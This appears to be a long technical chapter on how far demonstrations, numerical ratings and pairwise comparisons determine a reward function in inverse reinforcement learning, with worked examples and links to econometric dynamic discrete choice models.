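A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator evaluates each action as if they would act optimally from the next step on, while an MCE demonstrator takes their own future randomness into account. The four-outcome example has only one real decision, so both kinds of noisy demonstrator have the same policy there.

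For example, suppose one action leads to decision A, where all three actions earn 1, and another leads to decision B, where one action earns 1 and the other two are disastrous. Both decisions have an optimal value of 1, so a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses A and B equally often. An MCE demonstrator with β = 1 and γ = 0.9 chooses A about 2.7 times as often as B, because they can act at random there without losing anything.

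A learner who assumed the wrong one of these models would thus infer the wrong reward. But with the right model, both policies leave the same ambiguity. If R₁ and R₂ have the same MCE policy, their soft Q-functions can differ only by some number B(s) in each state, because only a shift that is the same for all actions leaves the probabilities unchanged. V_soft then shifts by B(s) as well. Solving the first equation for the expected reward gives

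r₁(s, a) = r₂(s, a) + B(s) − γE[B(S′)],

which is potential shaping with Φ = −B, apart from S′-redistribution.

### Why some mistakes are informative

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, who sometimes makes mistakes, reveals more about the reward than an optimal one. An optimal demonstrator never takes "safe", whether it is slightly worse than "risky" or much worse. A Boltzmann-rational one takes "safe" more often when it is only slightly worse, so we can infer how bad each mistake is from how often the demonstrator makes it.

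Mistakes reveal no such information if their probability doesn't depend on how much reward they lose. For example, an epsilon-greedy demonstrator takes an optimal action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random from all actions. The table gives the probabilities of "risky", "safe" and "wait" for three demonstrators under four reward functions from the example.

| Demonstrator | True R | Rival 1 | Rival 2 | R doubled |
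|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 0.93, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.93, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.93, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.93, 0.03, 0.03 |
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 1 | 0.72, 0.27, 0.01 | 0.72, 0.27, 0.01 | 0.94, 0.05, 0.02 | 0.88, 0.12, 0.00 |

The epsilon-greedy demonstrator makes many mistakes, but their policy depends only on which actions are optimal. It therefore determines R only up to optimality-preserving transformations, just as an optimal policy does. Only the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's policy distinguishes the true R from Rival 2. None of the three policies distinguishes R from Rival 1, which has the same Q⋆ as R.

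The extra information comes entirely from the assumed link between how bad a mistake is and how often the demonstrator makes it, so it is only as reliable as that assumption. It also becomes hard to collect as the demonstrator improves, because mistakes become rarer. With β = 10, the demonstrator would choose "wait" about four times in 10¹⁸ choices.

### Watching trajectories instead of policies

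Learners usually see a demonstrator's actions, not the probabilities with which the demonstrator chose them. With unlimited trajectories, they can work out these probabilities for every state the demonstrator visits, but they learn nothing directly about the probabilities in other states.

This makes little difference for Boltzmann-rational and MCE demonstrators. They take every action with positive probability, so they eventually visit every state reachable from the start. Skalse and colleagues show that these demonstrators' trajectories determine R up to potential shaping, S′-redistribution and a mask of unreachable transitions, such as leaving the vault with the valuables.

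Optimal demonstrators avoid many states that they could reach. Their trajectories reveal the set of optimal actions O(s) only for the states they visit, and in all other states O(s) could be any non-empty set of actions. The theorem for this case uses the same inequality with Ψ as the condition for shared optimal policies, but the actions for which equality holds need to match O(s) only in the visited states.

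Demonstrations still constrain the rewards in unvisited states. In the version of the example where w leads to a terminal state, the demonstrator always takes "risky" and never sees w. If the reward for leaving w were 100, with γ = 0.9 and the reward for reaching w still at 1, "wait" would be worth 1 + 0.9 × 100 = 91, and the demonstrator would have taken it. A leaving reward of 100 fits the data only if the reward for reaching w is below −85, so that "wait" is worth less than 5. The learner can assign an unvisited state any value, as long as the rewards for reaching it are low enough that the demonstrator would still avoid it.

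An agent that maximises such a learned reward does as well as the demonstrator from the usual starting states, because it never leaves the states for which the learner has data. If an accident puts it in another state, the demonstrations contain no information about what to do there. Its policy may therefore not be optimal under the stricter definition of optimality, which covers every state.

Epsilon-greedy trajectories reveal the optimal actions even in states that an optimal demonstrator would never visit. The epsilon-greedy demonstrator's random actions take it to every reachable state, and in each one it chooses the optimal actions more often than the others.

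### The same result in econometrics

Since the 1980s, economists have studied an equivalent problem, called dynamic discrete choice, in which they observe a series of decisions and try to recover the payoffs behind them. The classic example is John Rust's 1987 study of when to replace a bus engine.

In these models, each action in each period has a payoff r(s, a) plus a random shock that the decision-maker sees and the economist doesn't. The decision-maker always takes the action that is best once the shocks are included. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a standard model for the largest of many random quantities, the probability that a given action is best is proportional to the exponential of its value without the shock. If the shocks also have mean zero, the expected value of the best action is the logarithm of the sum of these exponentials.

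These are the equations of the MCE policy with β = 1. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the two models give the same policy and the same distribution of trajectories for any reward function and discount. So no amount of observed behaviour can show whether a demonstrator values randomness or always has a good reason that the observer can't see. In the example, the 27% of choices that go to "safe" might not be errors.

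Economists had therefore already studied the ambiguity of MCE demonstrations. Magnac and Thesmar's *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002) built on a 1993 paper by Hotz and Miller, who recovered differences in value from choice probabilities much as the calculation above does. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving that two payoff functions on states and actions produce the same choices exactly when they differ by a potential. Cao and colleagues gave the corresponding result for MCE policies in 2021. Skalse and colleagues added Boltzmann-rational demonstrators and rewards that depend on the next state, and this dependence adds S′-redistribution to the ambiguity.

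The version by Cao and colleagues is also a recipe. For β = 1, pick any function ν of states. Then

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + ν(s) − γE[ν(S′)]

is the only reward on states and actions that has π as its MCE policy and ν as its soft value function. An observed policy leaves one free number for each state, and filling in those numbers gives every candidate.

The simplest choice is ν = 0, which makes the reward equal to the log-probability of the action. At the start state of the example, this gives −0.33, −1.33 and −4.33, which are the true expected rewards of 5, 4 and 1 with 5.33 subtracted from each. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that this reward gives the correct difference in expected return between any two policies. For example, choosing between "risky" and "wait" by coin toss scores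 −2.33 on average and "safe" scores −1.33, a difference of 1, as under the true R. Comparing policies in the same environment therefore doesn't require settling on a reward function.

Most of these results assume finitely many states. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends identifiability results for MCE demonstrators to very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones.

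### When the structure of the task removes ambiguity

A deadline can remove most of the remaining ambiguity. Suppose the task ends after a fixed number of steps, the reward function is the same at every step, and the learner sees how an MCE demonstrator with β = 1 behaves at each step. At the last step, the demonstrator has no future to consider, so the log-probabilities of its actions give r(s, a) up to an unknown number c(s) for each state, which is also the soft value of s at that step. One step earlier, the demonstrator takes into account where each action leads, so the change in its behaviour between the two steps reveals how the expected value of c at the next state differs between actions.

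If the actions connect the states richly enough, these differences determine c up to a single constant. This fails if, for example, the agent alternates between two sets of states whatever it does. All actions available at any moment then lead into the same set, so the differences never relate c in one set to c in the other. Cao and colleagues give necessary and sufficient conditions for the differences to determine c up to a constant, generalising results that Kim, Garg and colleagues published in the same year. They also show that demonstrations under two different discounts, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies this setting further.

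Another approach is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. Two such rewards with the same MCE policy must differ by γE[Φ(S′)] − Φ(s) for some function Φ, and this difference can't depend on the action. The policy therefore determines the reward up to a constant if and only if constant functions are the only Φ whose expected next value, in each state, is the same for all actions. The state-only version of the four-outcome example doesn't meet this condition, because a Φ of 1 at h and −1 at l has an expected next value of zero for every action.

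Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a method by Fu, Luo and Levine, relies on this assumption. It trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's transitions from the agent's, and trains the agent to produce transitions that the classifier mistakes for the demonstrator's. The classifier uses a score that combines a state-only reward with a shaping term, and training is meant to separate the two.

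Kang shows that if adversarial training succeeds perfectly, the score equals log π(a | s), the log-probability of the demonstrator's action. Economists can already compute this from choice frequencies, so the adversarial training adds no information of its own. Splitting the score into a reward and a shaping term also requires that the true reward depend only on the state, that the environment be deterministic, and that its states be suitably connected and covered by the data. If any of these conditions fails, or if training stops short of the ideal solution, the split remains ambiguous.

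### Choosing one reward function

Many applications need a single reward function, so researchers add a rule for choosing one from the group. Early methods for optimal demonstrators, including Ng and Russell's, chose the reward that gives the demonstrated policy the largest possible advantage over the next-best alternative (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*). This rule excludes the zero reward. But if the rewards in the four-outcome example had to lie between −10 and 10, it would choose 10 for h and l and −10 for m and w, even though the demonstrations give no evidence that the safe option is that bad.

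Economists usually fix the reward of one "anchor" action in every state, often at zero. For an MCE demonstrator with β = 1, this is enough to recover everything else. Let a₀ be the anchor action. Its reward is zero, so its soft Q-value is γE[V_soft(S′)]. Its soft Q-value is also V_soft(s) + log π(a₀ | s), by the formula for the policy. Setting the two equal gives

V_soft(s) = −log π(a₀ | s) + γE[V_soft(S′)],

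where S′ is the state that follows a₀. This is the Bellman equation of an agent that always takes the anchor action and earns −log π(a₀ | s) each time, so it has exactly one solution. From V_soft and the policy the learner gets Q_soft for every action, and then the rewards.

With "wait" as the anchor at the start of the example, the method returns 4 for "risky", 3 for "safe" and 0 for "wait", each 1 less than the true value. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction because it rules out no pattern of preferences. This is true for behaviour in the same environment, where the recovered reward ranks all policies correctly. But the recovered values match the true rewards only if the analyst assumed the correct reward for the anchor. In Rust's study, the anchor is the decision to replace the engine, and the model takes the replacement cost as given. In many other tasks, nobody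 knows the true reward of any action.

van der Laan and colleagues generalise the anchor by fixing the average reward under a reference policy in each state. An anchor is the special case in which the reference policy always takes the same action. If the reference policy picks uniformly at random and its average reward is zero, the example gives about 1.67, 0.67 and −2.33. The gaps between actions are the same as before, and only the zero point has moved.

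Shehab and colleagues instead use assumptions about the structure of the reward. They consider tasks with a deadline in which the reward function may change over time. An MCE policy then determines the reward only up to one free number for every state at every step, and a reward that is constant over time may not fit the data. One of their methods aims to minimise the number of times the reward changes. It works backwards from the last step, extending the current interval while some constant reward explains the behaviour and starting a new interval when none does. They prove that this method finds the fewest possible changes in polynomial time.

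They tested the method in a grid of 25 cells over 50 steps, with ten random reward functions that each changed five times. Given the exact policy, the method found all the changes. To match this with a policy estimated from trajectories, it needed eight million of them. With one million it found 3.5 changes on average, and with 200,000 about one. Even with the exact policy, several constant rewards may fit the same interval, and the algorithm then picks one. Minimising the number of changes therefore narrows the set of possible rewards, but not always to a single one.

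Their other method assumes that the rewards at all steps are weighted sums of a few unknown features. They arrange the rewards in a matrix with one column per time step and look for a matrix of low rank, whose columns are all weighted sums of a few basic columns. Minimising rank directly is hard, so they instead minimise the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values.

In a test with two true features, one for a home cell and one for a water cell, this method recovered both more cleanly than an earlier one. But infinitely many pairs of features generate the same rewards, so Shehab and colleagues aligned theirs with the true pair before comparing them. The test shows that the method found the right space of features, but someone without the true pair could not have identified "home" and "water" within it. In both experiments, they also built the true reward to satisfy their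 assumption. If a real demonstrator's preferences drift gradually or involve many features, the same methods will still return a simple reward that fits the behaviour, and no one could tell from the behaviour alone that this reward is wrong.

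## What do numerical ratings reveal?

People can score an agent's attempts at a task instead of demonstrating it. What a score means depends on what the person scores and how they use the scale, even though a number seems more direct than a demonstration. We start with perfect raters, whose scores equal the true quantities, and then consider real people.

### Exact ratings

The most informative ratings give the return of every possible fragment. A single transition is a fragment of length one, and its return is its reward, so the learner can read the reward of every possible transition from the ratings. Skalse and colleagues conclude that the returns of fragments determine R up to a mask of impossible transitions. In the four-outcome example, only the 59 entries for impossible transitions remain unknown.

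The rater can also provide this information by scoring a clip of n steps and then the same clip with one more step, since the two returns differ by γⁿ times the reward for the extra step. Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens in general when clips have a minimum or maximum length.

Raters often score only complete attempts. Suppose the agent goes from a start state to a middle state and then to a terminal state, with γ = 0.5. Rewards of 2 and then 4 give a return of 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4. Rewards of 3 and then 2 also give 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4. A score for the whole attempt can't distinguish the two reward functions, because they differ by potential shaping with Φ = 2 at the middle state, which raises the first reward by 0.5 × 2 = 1 and lowers the second by 2.

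Skalse and colleagues prove that, as in this example, the exact returns of all possible trajectories from initial states determine R up to zero-initial potential shaping and a mask of unreachable transitions. Neither change affects these returns.

To see that nothing else is possible, suppose R and R′ give the same return to every trajectory that the rater scores. Take any reachable state s, a fragment ζ of n steps that leads to s from an initial state, and a trajectory ξ that continues from s. The complete trajectory returns G(ζ) + γⁿG(ξ) under R and G′(ζ) + γⁿG′(ξ) under R′. These are equal, so

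G(ξ) − G′(ξ) = [G′(ζ) − G(ζ)] / γⁿ.

The right-hand side doesn't depend on ξ, so the difference is the same for every continuation from s. Call it Φ(s). It is zero at an initial state, where ζ can be empty. Now suppose ξ starts with the transition from s to s′ under action a and continues with ξ′. The reward for this transition is the return of ξ minus γ times the return of ξ′, which gives

R′(s, a, s′) = [G(ξ) − Φ(s)] − γ[G(ξ′) − Φ(s′)] = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

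This is zero-initial shaping, and a mask covers any difference on unreachable transitions.

A rater could also score an action by how well things will go if the agent takes it. If the scores are exact, they are Q-values. In the two-step example, the Q-value at the start is 4 under both reward functions, but at the middle state it is 4 under one and 2 under the other. The learner can use these values to work out the first reward, which is 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 2 in one case and 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 3 in the other.

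The subtraction we used for Q⋆ recovers the expected rewards in any MDP, so Q-values determine R up to S′-redistribution. This holds for Q⋆, the soft Q-function, and Q^π for any policy π the learner knows. If the true reward doesn't depend on the next state, Q-values determine it completely. If it depends only on the current state, the value function of a known policy is enough to determine it.

Finally, the rater may score an action by its advantage, which is how much better it is than what the agent usually does. Advantages determine R up to S′-redistribution and potential shaping, by the same argument as for Boltzmann-rational demonstrators in the previous section. In the two-step example, the agent has only one action in each state, so every advantage is zero whatever the rewards are.

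The table shows which exact ratings can distinguish the two reward functions in the two-step example, and which can distinguish the true R from Rival 1 in the four-outcome example.

| What the rater scores | Determines R up to | Rewards 2, 4 or 3, 2? | True R or Rival 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragments | mask of impossible transitions | yes | yes |
| Whole trajectories from the start | zero-initial shaping, mask of unreachable transitions | no | yes |
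| Actions, by Q-value | S′-redistribution | yes | no |
| Actions, by advantage | S′-redistribution, potential shaping | no | no |

Whole-trajectory returns and Q-values each contain information the other lacks. A return depends on what happened, so it shows that h is worth 10 and not 6, but it merges the rewards along the way into one sum. A Q-value shows how much reward is still to come at each state but averages over chance outcomes.

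### What does a trainer's score measure?

Researchers have made different assumptions about which of these quantities a person's score for an action represents. TAMER, an early framework for training agents with human scores, fits a function to the scores and has the agent take the action with the highest predicted score. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021) describes this as equivalent to learning Q⋆ directly from the person, because people already consider an action's long-term consequences when they score it.

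*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) introduced COACH, a method that treats the scores as advantages. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) explains that it does so because trainers tend to praise decisions that are better than the agent's recent ones and criticise those that are worse. The same action can therefore earn praise early in training and criticism later.

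Mistaking advantages for Q-values can make the worse of two actions look better. Suppose the agent in the four-outcome example starts by always waiting. "Safe" is worth 3 more than "wait", so a trainer who thinks in advantages scores "safe" +3. Later, when the agent always takes "risky", the trainer scores "risky" 0 because it is no better than what the agent usually does. A learner that treats both scores as Q-values will rank "safe" above "risky". To use the scores correctly, the learner needs the policy the agent was following when the trainer gave each one.

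### Scales with unknown cut-offs

Even if everyone agrees on what to score, people rarely report exact returns. They usually choose a point on a scale, such as the 1-to-10 scale in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025). A clip rated 8 needn't have twice the return of a clip rated 4.

A standard statistical model treats each point on a rating scale as an interval of utility. *Designing Customer Feedback for Subscription Boxes* (2026) uses this model for customers who rate products. Thresholds divide the possible utilities into intervals, and each customer reports the interval that contains their utility for the product.

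Suppose someone rates the four outcomes in the example on a five-point scale, with cut-offs at rewards of 0.5, 2, 5 and 8. They give l a score of 1, w a 2, m a 3 and h a 5. A learner who doesn't know the cut-offs could explain the same scores with a reward of 7 for h and a top cut-off of 6. As we saw earlier, lowering the reward for h to 7 makes "safe" the best action, so these ratings don't even determine the optimal policy.

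The problem remains even when the cut-offs are known. Rewards of 8.5 for h, 0 for l and 4.5 for m all lie in the right intervals, and they make "safe" (4.5) better than "risky" (4.25). The theorems about exact returns therefore don't apply to such a scale. When the cut-offs are unknown, the ratings aren't even a function of R alone, because the same R produces different ratings under different cut-offs.

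Inconsistent ratings can reveal more than consistent ones, just as a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator reveals more than an optimal one. The customer model adds normally distributed noise to each utility, so the same product can get different scores. If the same model applied to clips of behaviour, the learner could infer their returns from how often they get each score. For example, if half of one clip's scores are 3 or lower, but only 16% of another clip's are, the second clip's return is higher by about one standard deviation of the noise, wherever the cut-off between 3 and 4 lies.

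With unlimited ratings, the learner could recover every return up to a shared constant and the unknown scale of the noise. But this works only if the noise has the assumed distribution and everyone uses the same cut-offs. Recovering a clip's return also takes many ratings when that return is far above or below all the cut-offs, because nearly everyone gives the clip the same score.

Real raters use the same scale differently. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025), which studies how people score the severity of safety violations, warns that some raters may use only the ends of the scale and others may cluster their scores around a few points. It proposes a weaker test of whether a rater's scores are meaningful: a higher score should make it more likely that the true severity exceeds any given threshold. A rater can pass this test without using equally spaced cut-offs, but nobody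 can check the result directly because true severity can't be observed.

### Learning from human ratings

*Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that estimates the cut-offs along with the reward. It rescales the predicted returns of the rated clips to between 0 and 1, then chooses cut-offs that put as many clips in each class as the rater did. If the rater called 30 of 100 clips "bad", the lowest cut-off goes between the 30th and 31st lowest predicted returns. Training adjusts the reward function so that each clip's return falls in the class the rater chose, ideally near the middle of that class.

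But a rating of "good" gives no reason to think that a clip is in the middle of the good ones. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) shows that the true reward function may not minimise White and colleagues' training loss, because that loss favours the middle of each class. The paper's method, R4, assumes only that a clip with a higher rating has a higher return. It repeatedly draws one clip from each class, ranks the clips by predicted return, and penalises the squared difference between each clip's rank and its rating.

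If the ratings contain no errors and the model can represent the true reward, the reward functions that minimise this loss are exactly those that agree with the order of the ratings. R4 excludes no reward function that the ratings allow. But that set can be large, and in the four-outcome example it includes the function with a reward of 7 for h, so an agent trained on a reward function learned this way could still learn to take "safe".

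Kharyal and colleagues calculate that when ratings are noisy, the loss is lowest when each clip's rank matches its average rating. The method should therefore still find the correct order if better clips get higher ratings on average. However, the calculation ignores how noise affects which clips the method draws from each class.

Kharyal and colleagues compared the two methods on ratings from eight people, who watched clips of a simulated arm reaching for a target, a one-legged robot hopping, or both. Participants chose their own scales, using between 4 and 12 classes, and could extend them if they saw something worse than their lowest score. For each task, the researchers sampled 100 ratings per person, used them to train separate reward functions for each person, and then trained agents on those functions.

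On the reaching task, agents trained with R4 had an average final return of −27.7, measured by the simulator's own reward, compared with −44.6 for the earlier method. On the hopping task, the averages were 1,410 with R4 and 724 with the earlier method. Both methods had the same ratings, so R4 did better because it treated them only as an order, while the earlier method also assumed that returns cluster in the middle of each class.

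These results are consistent with the example in which ratings fail to identify the best action. That failure requires an action whose outcome is random, such as "risky", and these simulated robots' movements involve little randomness.

The participants also often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns under the simulator's reward. Kharyal and colleagues see this as evidence that human ratings capture preferences that the simulator's reward leaves out. The participants could also have rated inconsistently, and we can't distinguish between these explanations by comparing the ratings with the simulator's reward.

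White and colleagues had earlier tested how quickly people can give ratings. Twenty participants each spent 30 minutes rating clips of one to two seconds as good or bad, and another 30 minutes choosing the better clip from pairs. They gave about 14 ratings a minute, compared with 8.7 comparisons. In the two tasks that the researchers could score automatically, agents trained on ratings did at least as well as those trained on comparisons. Participants found rating less demanding, though they liked both methods equally. A rating with only two classes is no more detailed than a comparison, so the experiment shows that rating is faster and less demanding but doesn't test whether finer scales provide more information.

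Finer scales provide more information if people can use them consistently. In another test, one of the researchers rated clips of a running robot on scales with two to eight classes. The agents learned better with three to seven classes than with two or eight, perhaps because it is hard to give eight classes distinct meanings. This evidence is weak because it comes from one rater and three runs per scale.

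Inaccurate scores can also put clips in the wrong order. *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) argues that nobody can score hundreds of trajectories accurately. It simulates the errors by adding random noise to correct scores and rounding to the nearest half point. With a noise variance of 0.4, the rank correlation between the noisy and correct scores was about 0.8, where 1 means the same order. Doubling the variance lowered it to about 0.65.

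People's standards can drift too. White and colleagues expect fatigue and wandering attention to make ratings less consistent over a session, and Kharyal and colleagues note that people adjust their standards as they see better or worse behaviour. Someone might rate a clip 4 early on and 3 later, even though its return hasn't changed. Pooling ratings from several people creates the same problem, because one person's 4 may be another's 3. Asking people to put a price on the difference between two options, as *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) does for language-model answers, at least gives their numbers a common unit.

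## What do comparisons between behaviours reveal?

Instead of scoring behaviour on a scale, people can watch two examples and choose the better one. But a single choice shows only which example is better, not by how much. Whether the learner can find out more depends on which pieces of behaviour people compare and, surprisingly, on whether they make mistakes.

### Comparisons without mistakes

Suppose a person compares trajectory fragments, always prefers the one with the higher return, and reports a tie when the returns are equal. A learner with unlimited answers knows the whole ranking of fragments, which is a total preorder. This information is ordinal, meaning it concerns only the order. Cardinal information would also show how large the differences in return are, at least relative to one another.

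Skalse and colleagues show that how much ambiguity this ranking leaves depends on the environment, within limits. The ranking never determines the scale of the reward or the rewards of impossible transitions. Any further ambiguity is limited to zero-preserving monotonic transformations, which change the reward values but preserve their order and keep zero at zero.

The upper limit comes from the shortest fragments. A single transition is a fragment, so if a change to the reward function reverses the order of two possible transitions, the person's answer changes when they compare those two directly. The empty fragment always has a return of zero, so the comparison between it and a possible transition changes if the transition's reward becomes zero or stops being zero.

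An environment with one state and two actions, a and b, reaches the lower limit. Action a earns 1 and action b earns 1 + γ. Taking a twice gives a discounted return of 1 + γ, so the person is indifferent between that and taking b once. Any reward function that fits the data must therefore make the reward for b (1 + γ) times the reward for a. (Skalse and colleagues print this equation with the two rewards swapped.) Both rewards must also be positive, because the person prefers either action to the empty fragment. The reward functions that fit the data are therefore the positive multiples of the original.

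To show that the upper limit can also be reached, the same proof uses an environment in which the agent moves from one state to another for a positive reward, then stays there and earns zero. Every non-empty fragment from the starting state has the same positive return, and all other fragments return zero, so the ranking is the same for any positive reward. But this environment has only one non-zero reward, so changing its size only scales the reward function, and the two limits coincide there.

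The four-outcome example shows the difference between them. In it, each trajectory earns one reward, for h, l, m or w, and then zeros. No fragment contains more than one non-zero reward, so the person's answers depend only on how the four rewards rank against each other and against zero. Lowering the reward for h from 10 to 7 changes none of these answers, but it makes "safe" the best action.

The answers fit any reward for h above 4. "Risky" is best if that reward is above 8 and "safe" is best if it is below 8, and no comparison of fragments can show which is true. But the learner can rule out "wait", since it is certain to lead to a worse outcome than "safe".

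Many environments fall between these extremes, because the agent can collect several small rewards in place of one large one. Comparisons can then narrow down the relative sizes of the rewards, even though the person never states them. Suppose γ is 0.9 and, in the one-state environment, a earns 1 and b earns 2.5. The person prefers taking b once to taking a twice (a return of 1.9), but prefers taking a three times (2.71) to taking b once. So b must be worth between 1.9 and 2.71 times as much as a. The person also prefers taking b twice to taking a six times, which raises the lower end of the range to about 2.47.

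### Comparing whole trajectories

If the person compares only complete trajectories from the initial states, less is known about which changes to the reward preserve the ranking. Skalse and colleagues prove that k-initial potential shaping, positive linear scaling and a mask of unreachable transitions preserve it, but they note that in some environments other changes do too. Lowering h to 7 in the four-outcome example is one such change.

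A later theorem shows that the ranking can reveal much more if it covers enough trajectories. It comes from *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), a paper about what reward functions can express. Economists model caution about money with a utility function that rises more and more slowly as wealth grows. Skalse and Abate asked whether a designer could make an agent cautious in the same way, by giving it a new reward function whose return is a concave function of the old return. They found that this is impossible in general.

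Their theorem applies to rewards that depend on the state and action, with a discount of at least 0.5. If two reward functions rank all infinite sequences of state-action pairs the same way, including sequences the environment could not produce, then their returns satisfy G₁ = bG₂ + a for some positive b and some a. A concave, non-linear function of the return would preserve the ranking but violate this equation, so no reward function can have it as its return, except in the trivial case where the function makes no difference.

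The proof relies on exact ties between trajectories. For example, suppose three state-action pairs earn 10, 4 and 0, and γ is 1/2. A trajectory that earns 4 at every step returns 4/(1 − 1/2) = 8. A trajectory that repeats the pattern 0, 10, 10, 0 forever returns (5 + 2.5)/(1 − 1/16), which is also 8, so the person is indifferent between them. If the pair that earns 10 earned 7 instead, the repeating pattern would return only 5.6 and the person would prefer the first trajectory.

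The same method works for any reward. When γ is at least 1/2, every number between 0 and 1/(1 − γ) is a sum of different powers of γ, so we can build a trajectory with any return between the two extremes by using the best pair at some steps and the worst at the rest. For each other pair, one of these trajectories ties with repeating that pair forever. From the tie, the learner can work out what fraction of the way from the worst reward to the best that pair's reward lies. Once the learner knows this fraction for every pair, only the scale of the rewards and an added constant remain unknown.

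This is ambiguity up to positive scaling and k-initial potential shaping. Here the potential must be the same in every state, because the reward does not depend on the next state and the theorem allows any state to follow any other. Shaping therefore only adds the same constant to every reward.

Skalse and Abate were unsure whether the condition on γ is necessary, but some condition of this kind is. Suppose γ is 0.1 and three pairs earn 10, 5 and 0. At the first step where two trajectories differ, their rewards differ by at least 5. Later steps can make up at most 0.1 × 10/0.9, or about 1.1, so the first difference always decides the comparison. This is still true if the 5 becomes a 6, so the ranking stays the same even though the rewards are no longer evenly spaced. This hardly matters in practice, because γ is almost always well above 0.5.

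The four-outcome example, where comparisons cannot determine whether h is worth 10 or 7, is an exception to the theorem. The agent in the example earns one reward and stops, so the person can never compare a long run of 10s and 0s with a long run of 4s. Skalse and Abate mention this exception for tree-shaped environments, where every branch ends in a state with zero reward and a second reward function can transform the returns nonlinearly.

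They consider the full set of trajectories more relevant, because a reward function tailored to one environment's structure requires detailed knowledge of it and may fail in another. This is a good reason for someone who designs rewards, but a learner usually gets comparisons of things an agent has actually done. To use the theorem in the four-outcome example, the learner would have to ask people about behaviour they can only imagine, such as reaching h repeatedly.

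In some environments, every imaginable trajectory is possible. With only one state, for example, the agent can take its actions in any order. The theorem then applies to ordinary comparisons, which determine the reward up to scaling and an added constant when γ is at least 0.5. This answers a question Skalse and colleagues left open, whether in any environment scaling is the only zero-preserving monotonic transformation that leaves the ranking of trajectories unchanged. This is true of a one-state environment with rewards of 10, 4 and 0.

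### Why mistakes help

Real people sometimes choose the worse option, and the most common model of their mistakes is the Boltzmann or Bradley-Terry model. A person who compares fragments ζ₁ and ζ₂ prefers ζ₂ with probability

P = exp(βG(ζ₂)) / [exp(βG(ζ₁)) + exp(βG(ζ₂))].

Rearranging this gives

log[P/(1 − P)] = β · [G(ζ₂) − G(ζ₁)].

The left-hand side is called the log-odds of the choice. If two fragments have equal returns, the person picks each half the time, and mistakes become rarer as the difference in return grows. A learner that knows β and P can therefore work out the exact difference in return.

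In the four-outcome example with β = 1, the person prefers h to m with probability 0.9975 if h is worth 10, and with probability 0.953 if h is worth 7. The log-odds are 6 in the first case and 3 in the second, which equal the differences in reward between h and m. The person also prefers m to l with probability 0.982, for log-odds of 4. The learner can add the two differences to find whether h is 10 or 7 above l, and therefore whether "risky" or "safe" is the better action.

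If people compare fragments of every length, Skalse and colleagues show that Boltzmann comparisons determine R up to a mask of impossible transitions. The learner only needs to compare each possible transition with the empty fragment. The return of the transition is its reward and the return of the empty fragment is zero, so

R(s, a, s′) = (1/β) · log[P/(1 − P)],

where P is the probability that the person prefers the transition. For example, someone with β = 1 prefers reaching w to the empty fragment 73.1% of the time, and the logarithm of 0.731/0.269 is 1. These choices identify the reward as precisely as exact numerical ratings of every fragment would.

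Complete trajectories have no such fixed zero point. From a person's error-prone choices between them, the learner can work out how much better or worse each trajectory is than a chosen reference, but not the return of the reference itself. The choices therefore reveal everything that exact ratings of every trajectory would, except for one constant shared by all the returns. Exact returns determine the reward up to zero-initial potential shaping and a mask of unreachable transitions, and the unknown constant k extends this to k-initial shaping.

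Boltzmann comparisons are also strictly more informative than comparisons without mistakes. The choice probabilities determine the error-free ranking, because the person chooses the better option more than half the time. That ranking isn't enough to recover the probabilities, because someone who never makes mistakes chooses h over m every time, whether h is worth 10 or 7.

As with demonstrations, mistakes are informative only if their frequency depends on how much better one option is than the other. If a person picks the worse option one time in five, whatever the options are, they choose h over m 80% of the time under either reward, and the learner learns only the ranking. Skalse and colleagues stress that their results rely heavily on the precise form of the noise, and that many other kinds of noise would reveal no cardinal information.

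The learner also has to know the form of the noise. If it knows the form but not β, it loses only the scale of the reward. In the example, it can still tell whether the gap between h and m is 1.5 times the gap between m and l, as it is when h is worth 10, or 0.75 times, as it is when h is worth 7.

The learner could choose correctly here even without the exact formula. "Risky" is an even chance of h or l, so it is better than "safe" if h is further above m than m is above l. As long as larger gaps lead to fewer mistakes, the learner only has to check whether the person makes mistakes less often when comparing h with m than when comparing m with l.

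To evaluate an uneven gamble correctly, a learner needs the right formula for the person's errors. Suppose "risky" leads to h with probability 0.4 and h is worth 9.5, so that "risky" is worth 3.8 and "safe" is worth 4. Suppose also that the person misjudges the gap between two outcomes by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. They then prefer h to m 99.7% of the time and m to l 97.7% of the time. A learner that applies the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 to these frequencies concludes that m is 3.76 above l and h is 9.57 above l. It therefore values "risky" at 3.83 and "safe" at 3.76, and wrongly prefers "risky" even though it has measured every frequency perfectly.

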